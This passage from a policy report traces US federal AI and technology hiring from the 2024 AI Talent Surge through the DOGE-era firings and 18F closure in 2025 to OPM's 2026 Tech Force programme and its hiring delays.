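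Hiring slowed after March 2024, as Ho's warning would suggest. The missing forecast may have been to blame, but tight budgets and long background checks could have had the same effect.

### Deadlines met, results unmeasured

GAO's September 2024 review was much more favorable. GAO examined 13 of the order's requirements and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. Seven came from the hiring section, including those covering the Task Force, OPM's decisions on direct hire and excepted-service appointments, shared recruitment, and pay guidance.

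GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables, then checked documents and interviewed officials. Some of these requirements were easy to meet. For example, the order told the board that manages a government technology fund to "consider" giving priority to AI projects, and GAO marked this as fully implemented after officials said the board had discussed the idea at two meetings. GAO also concluded that the government was "likely" to gain AI expertise faster, but it did not examine what the new employees had accomplished.

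According to the White House, the recruits' work included writing policy on the government's use of AI, advising on AI investments and helping agencies explore AI for processing permits. The White House did not report whether permits were issued faster or whether agencies avoided bad purchases. GAO had found a similar gap at the Digital Service eight years earlier.

### What the Task Force could not fix

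Agencies told the Task Force that they needed over 350 people beyond the 500 they planned to hire. The Task Force also acknowledged that the government could not match private pay for technical roles. The gap was very large for the most senior people. David Mathison, who founded a conference for chief AI officers, told Federal News Network that technology and financial companies paid such officers $600,000 to $1.2 million a year. Many agencies had instead given the chief AI officer title to an executive who already had another job, often the chief information officer.

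Hiring more people would not have been enough, because a machine-learning engineer without data or computing power can do little except give advice. The Task Force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and more than half thought their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. About half said they had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit it, and a similar share said there was no clear process for requesting them. The sample was small, averaging fewer than five people per agency, and the Task Force did not explain how it chose them.

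The Task Force's first request to Congress was for money. President Biden's budget for fiscal 2025 proposed $70 million for responsible AI work and chief AI officers at agencies, $20 million for talent at the Digital Service and $8 million for AI hiring on digital teams at 11 agencies. Smaller sums would have paid for AI training at GSA, a recruiting team at OPM and more staff to support the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps. The requests totaled about $110 million. But Congress never passed regular spending bills for that year. In March 2025 it extended funding for the rest of the fiscal year, mostly at 2024 levels, which left little room for new items.

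The Task Force also wanted Congress to lift the cap on the GSA fund that supported the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps, so that the programs could grow with demand, and to give the Digital Corps a permanent legal basis. The cap probably stayed, because the March 2025 law generally kept the previous year's conditions, and Congress did not give the Digital Corps a permanent legal basis. In July 2024, the White House announced nearly $100 million in funding commitments from across the technology world, but these were meant to support public-interest technology more broadly.

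Congress acted on hiring methods before it acted on pay. The Task Force modeled its proposed recruiting team on part of the Chance to Compete Act, a 2022 bill. A later version of the bill became law in December 2024. A year later, members of Congress were still proposing teams to recruit AI specialists, now through a new bill called the AI Talent Act, according to Government Executive.

OPM had sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special salary rates for technology jobs, critical position pay and student loan repayments. It also wanted new payments for critical skills and on-call work, and the power to let agencies approve larger retention incentives themselves. The proposal seems to have made little progress. Special rates remain under the same ceiling as other General Schedule pay, and in January 2026 the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation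 in Federal Agencies* still called for a pay system that responds to the market for each occupation. It also said that Congress lacked good data on agencies' occupations and talent gaps, much as Ho had two years earlier. In August 2026, OPM changed its own rules to make critical position pay easier to approve.

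## The 2025 conversion and closures, and the return to hiring in 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the White House mandate for the AI Talent Surge, but the people agencies had hired under it kept their jobs for the moment. Executive Order 14158, signed the same day and published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President’s “Department of Government Efficiency”* (2025), changed the older programs more by turning the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the administration's cost-cutting drive, associated mainly with Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. Despite its name, it was not a cabinet department.

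### From Digital Service to DOGE Service

The office kept its initials, USDS, but moved out of OMB, and its administrator now reported to the White House chief of staff. Trump also set up a temporary organization within USDS to carry out an 18-month agenda and scheduled it to close on 4 July 2026. The head of such an organization can appoint people to excepted-service jobs that last until it closes.

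Every agency also had 30 days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads had to give the DOGE Service full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. The Digital Service had relied much more on persuading agency leaders to work with it.

The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal technology, which was close to what the Digital Service already did. But in February 2025 Trump signed further orders on cutting staff, regulations and spending (GAO, *DOGE*, 2026), and the DOGE Service and agency teams became part of that work.

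It was not clear who ran the office. Trump called Musk the leader of the whole effort, but Musk was a White House adviser and held no position in the DOGE Service. Steve Davis, who had cut costs at Musk's companies, had authority over hiring for the temporary organization until 18 February. Amy Gleason, a former Digital Service adviser, became acting administrator that day. OMB director Russell Vought later told Congress that Davis had led the office.

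### The February firings and the end of 18F

On 14 February, before Gleason took over, an unsigned email from a DOGE account dismissed a large part of the old Digital Service staff. Accounts of the number range from about 50 of some 200 people to a third of the office, the share given in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025). One of those fired was a designer who worked on projects with the Department of Veterans Affairs.

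Later that month, 21 more employees resigned together. They said they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services." One was Anne Marshall, the office's director of data science and engineering, who had spent 13 years at Amazon. Another, Itir Cole, had worked on disease-tracking software at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Cole wrote that nearly all of the team there had been fired and locked out of their computers with no time to hand over their work.

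At a cabinet meeting that week, Musk defended the cuts on fiscal grounds, pointing out that interest on the national debt exceeded defense spending and warning that the country would go bankrupt. His argument supports spending less, but it doesn't explain why a small office of engineers should shrink. Naveen Eluthesen, one of the engineers who resigned, said the team's work saved taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though nobody outside the office appears to have checked that figure. The White House did not answer Goldman's questions.

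GSA eliminated 18F next, calling it "non-critical." TTS director Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, told the office's staff by email at about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* cited two 18F employees who said about 90 people were affected, while Federal News Network counted about 85. The staff seem to have lost access to their government email at once. 18F had not finished its work for the Justice Department or its improvements to weather.gov, and FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch* reported that it was unclear what client agencies would do.

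Shedd cited guidance to cut "non-essential consulting" and an 11 February executive order on reducing the workforce. The order directed agencies to look first at offices whose work no law required. That made 18F vulnerable, but GSA kept the Digital Corps, which had no statute either.

Politics probably mattered too. Weeks earlier, Musk had announced on X that 18F had been "deleted," while reposting an account that called it a "far left government computer office." That account pointed to 18F's work on Direct File, the IRS's free tax-filing service. 18F's years of losses would have been a more conventional reason to close it, but neither outlet reported Shedd mentioning them.

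GSA said it had spared every other TTS program that night. But it had already dismissed some of its newer technologists, and Shedd warned the remaining staff to expect more change.

### What became of the Surge's hires

Agencies across the federal government began dismissing probationary employees in February 2025. Courts ordered agencies to reinstate some of them, but the Supreme Court put those orders on hold. The Surge's recruits were unusually vulnerable to these dismissals because almost all had joined since October 2023 and many were still on probation.

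Bennett (2025) reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that DOGE had fired hundreds of recent technology hires and that most of the Surge's experts were gone. The only figure for how many remained comes from Angelica Quirarte, who joined the government in early 2024 and helped recruit about 250 of the experts. In April 2025, she estimated that about 10% were still in federal jobs, which would be roughly 25 people.

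This is one person's estimate, and it probably rests on contacts rather than personnel records, because Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration. It may also be too low. The Surge's planners expected 52 recruits from the Digital Corps in the summer of 2024, all on two-year fellowships, and in July 2026 the Corps graduated its largest class so far (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). If even half of those 52 recruits finished their fellowships, they alone would exceed Quirarte's estimate of 25.

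According to GAO, 28% of probationary employees at the Commerce Department left during 2025, compared with 21% of all its employees. At DHS the shares were 18% and 11%, but nearly half of the probationary employees who left had worked for the Transportation Security Administration. These figures do not separate AI specialists from other employees, and nobody appears to have published how many of the roughly 30 members of the DHS AI Corps stayed.

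The AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also faced losses. Frazier wrote in February 2025 that the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency. The planned dismissals covered far more than AI staff. The Commerce Department kept the institute and renamed it in June. It is unclear how many of its original experts remained.

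Meanwhile, the administration wanted more people like the ones who were leaving. In memo M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, Vought told agencies to focus recruiting on people who had already designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the Biden White House's national AI office, thought many such people would now hesitate to work for the government.

### What survived

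Most of the DOGE Service's staff left while it was still operating. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office of the President at some point between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, and at least 128 of them had left by the end of that period. The count covers everyone GAO could identify at the DOGE Service, including people the old Digital Service had hired, not just Musk's team.

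A narrower count is a better measure of the loss of technical staff. GAO found 127 employees with the title of digital services expert or consultant, who worked in areas such as design and engineering. Only 20 of them were still there on 16 January 2026. Some of the other 107 would have left anyway, since jobs at the office last no more than four years. The White House did not supply the records GAO asked for, so GAO worked largely from court filings and agencies' replies, and its list may miss some of the roughly 220 people who worked at the Digital Service in 2024.

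DOGE's temporary organization ended on 4 July 2026, which Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, described as the day DOGE formally shut down. The order left the DOGE Service in place, and GAO noted that its staff and people at other agencies could continue some of the same work. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the office was expanding. However, the Office of Government Ethics told GAO that it had no plans to review the DOGE Service's ethics program in the next four years, citing the end of the temporary organization.

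The Innovation Fellows program, which Congress requires GSA to run, continued on a small scale. Its 2026 class has 17 people, who will spend a year at ten agencies, according to Federal News Network's *Lawmakers look to strengthen protections against fraud across government* (2026). As of May 2026, the Digital Corps had not brought in a new class since Trump returned to office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). If GSA had still not recruited one by July, the Corps had no fellows left after its graduation.

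### Tech Force

By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 information technology workers since Trump took office, according to OPM data in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The IRS lost at least 2,000, about a quarter of its technology staff, through the administration's deferred resignation offer alone.

OPM announced the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025. It planned to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years under Schedule A. OPM recruits and tests the applicants and passes a list to the agencies, which choose whom to hire and pay for them from their own budgets. Tech Force fellows work full time for one agency, on whatever its leaders consider most important. OPM director Scott Kupor contrasted this with the Digital Service, whose staff moved from project to project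 (Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025)).

The pay is high for beginners. Fellows enter at grade GS-14 and earn $150,000 to $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows at $86,000. The General Schedule caps pay at about $200,000. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the applicants lacked the experience usual at GS-14 and wondered how their pay would affect the morale of the teams they joined.

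About 30 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, signed up at the start, and the total reached about 40 by May. They can offer training and mentors, nominate their own employees, and commit to considering fellows for jobs afterwards. They are also supposed to supply experienced managers, who take unpaid leave to run teams of fellows.

Kupor hoped to have the first cohort at work by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2025). The Institute for Law & AI described a slower schedule, with a pilot group in the spring and the full 1,000 by September. OPM missed both dates.

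| Date in 2026 | Fellows at work | OPM's target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | None | Up to 1,000 |
| Late May | About 10 | None given |
| June | About 60 | More than 100 |
| End of summer | Not reported | 300 to 500 |
| 17 November | About 500 | 1,000 |

The November figure of 500 comes from Kupor, as reported by Alder (2026) in *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. It is half the goal and about twice the total reported for the Surge after its first year, though the two totals are not strictly comparable because the Surge total included only AI and AI-enabling roles. Most of the 500 started after June. They equal about 3% of the 16,500 people lost.

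### Why it took so long

In January 2026 Kupor expected a shortage of candidates rather than jobs, telling Nextgov/FCW that "our big challenge is supply" (*Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline*, 2026). About 35,000 people had expressed interest, though just under 10,000 had applied by March (Federal News Network, *First Look*, 2026). By mid-April OPM was offering agencies more than 700 screened candidates. Six weeks later agencies had hired about 200 of them, but only about ten had started work, and the delay was by then mostly inside the agencies.

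Personnel offices were not used to hiring from a central list and were unsure which rules applied. Agencies must usually give priority to laid-off federal employees, for instance, but Tech Force's hiring authority exempts it from that rule, so technologists who lost their jobs in 2025 got no priority for its positions. The chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development said he would hire 50 to 100 fellows if he could, but the department's first recruits were only reaching background checks in late May. The Energy Department's chief information officer also complained of slow onboarding.

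Pete Waterman, director of FedRAMP, the GSA program that vets cloud services for federal use, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. Waterman was then briefly on administrative leave because of the post.

Congress gave agencies no funds specifically for Tech Force, which may have slowed hiring further. The older Presidential Management Fellows program shows the risk. OPM also chose that program's finalists and left the hiring to agencies, which had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired. The Institute for Law & AI found that, over the program's last ten years, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job.

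OPM's defense is that building a program takes time. Kupor said in November that Tech Force was "going really well," and a spokesperson said that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that OPM would reach its goal. OPM has kept expanding the effort. It launched a version for NASA in March, and the Pentagon opened a "War Force" track in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). In August, OPM set a government-wide goal for early-career people to make up at least 33% of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

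### Managers with company stock

Managers on loan from technology companies raise a legal problem that the fellows mostly don't. These companies pay senior staff partly in restricted stock units, which are shares that employees come to own over several years. A manager on leave from Nvidia could therefore receive Nvidia shares while working for the government, and a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 209, bars outside pay for government work.

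OPM argued that the shares are payment for earlier work at the company, and that making people forfeit them would be unworkable because nearly everyone it wanted to hire from the private sector had such stock. The Justice Department agreed on 3 March 2026, concluding in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* that the vesting of previously earned stock units during government service does not, on its face, break that law.

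A separate statute bars federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect their financial interests. The Justice Department touched on it only briefly because OPM had asked it to assume that managers would stay out of any matter affecting their company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in the George W. Bush White House, said "that's where the danger is" in *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). He would not have let someone who held AI stock advise the government on AI. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who might still be beholden to a company.

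Painter's objection is stronger for some jobs than others. A manager from a cloud company could probably fix a benefits database without a conflict of interest, but not choose where to host it. Strict recusal might also rule out the work the manager was hired to do. The practical risk was still small in May, when OPM was onboarding only three or four of the more than 100 managers it had planned for.

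### After two years

OPM does not necessarily expect Tech Force fellows to stay in government, and part of its pitch is that companies will value the experience, which sets the program apart from the Digital Corps. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the president grant non-competitive eligibility, ideally for three years, to fellows who want to stay, so that they could also leave for a company and come back.

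A House bill reported in November 2026 would address the same problem by giving federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs, according to Government Executive's *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (2026). If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The first Tech Force terms end in 2028.
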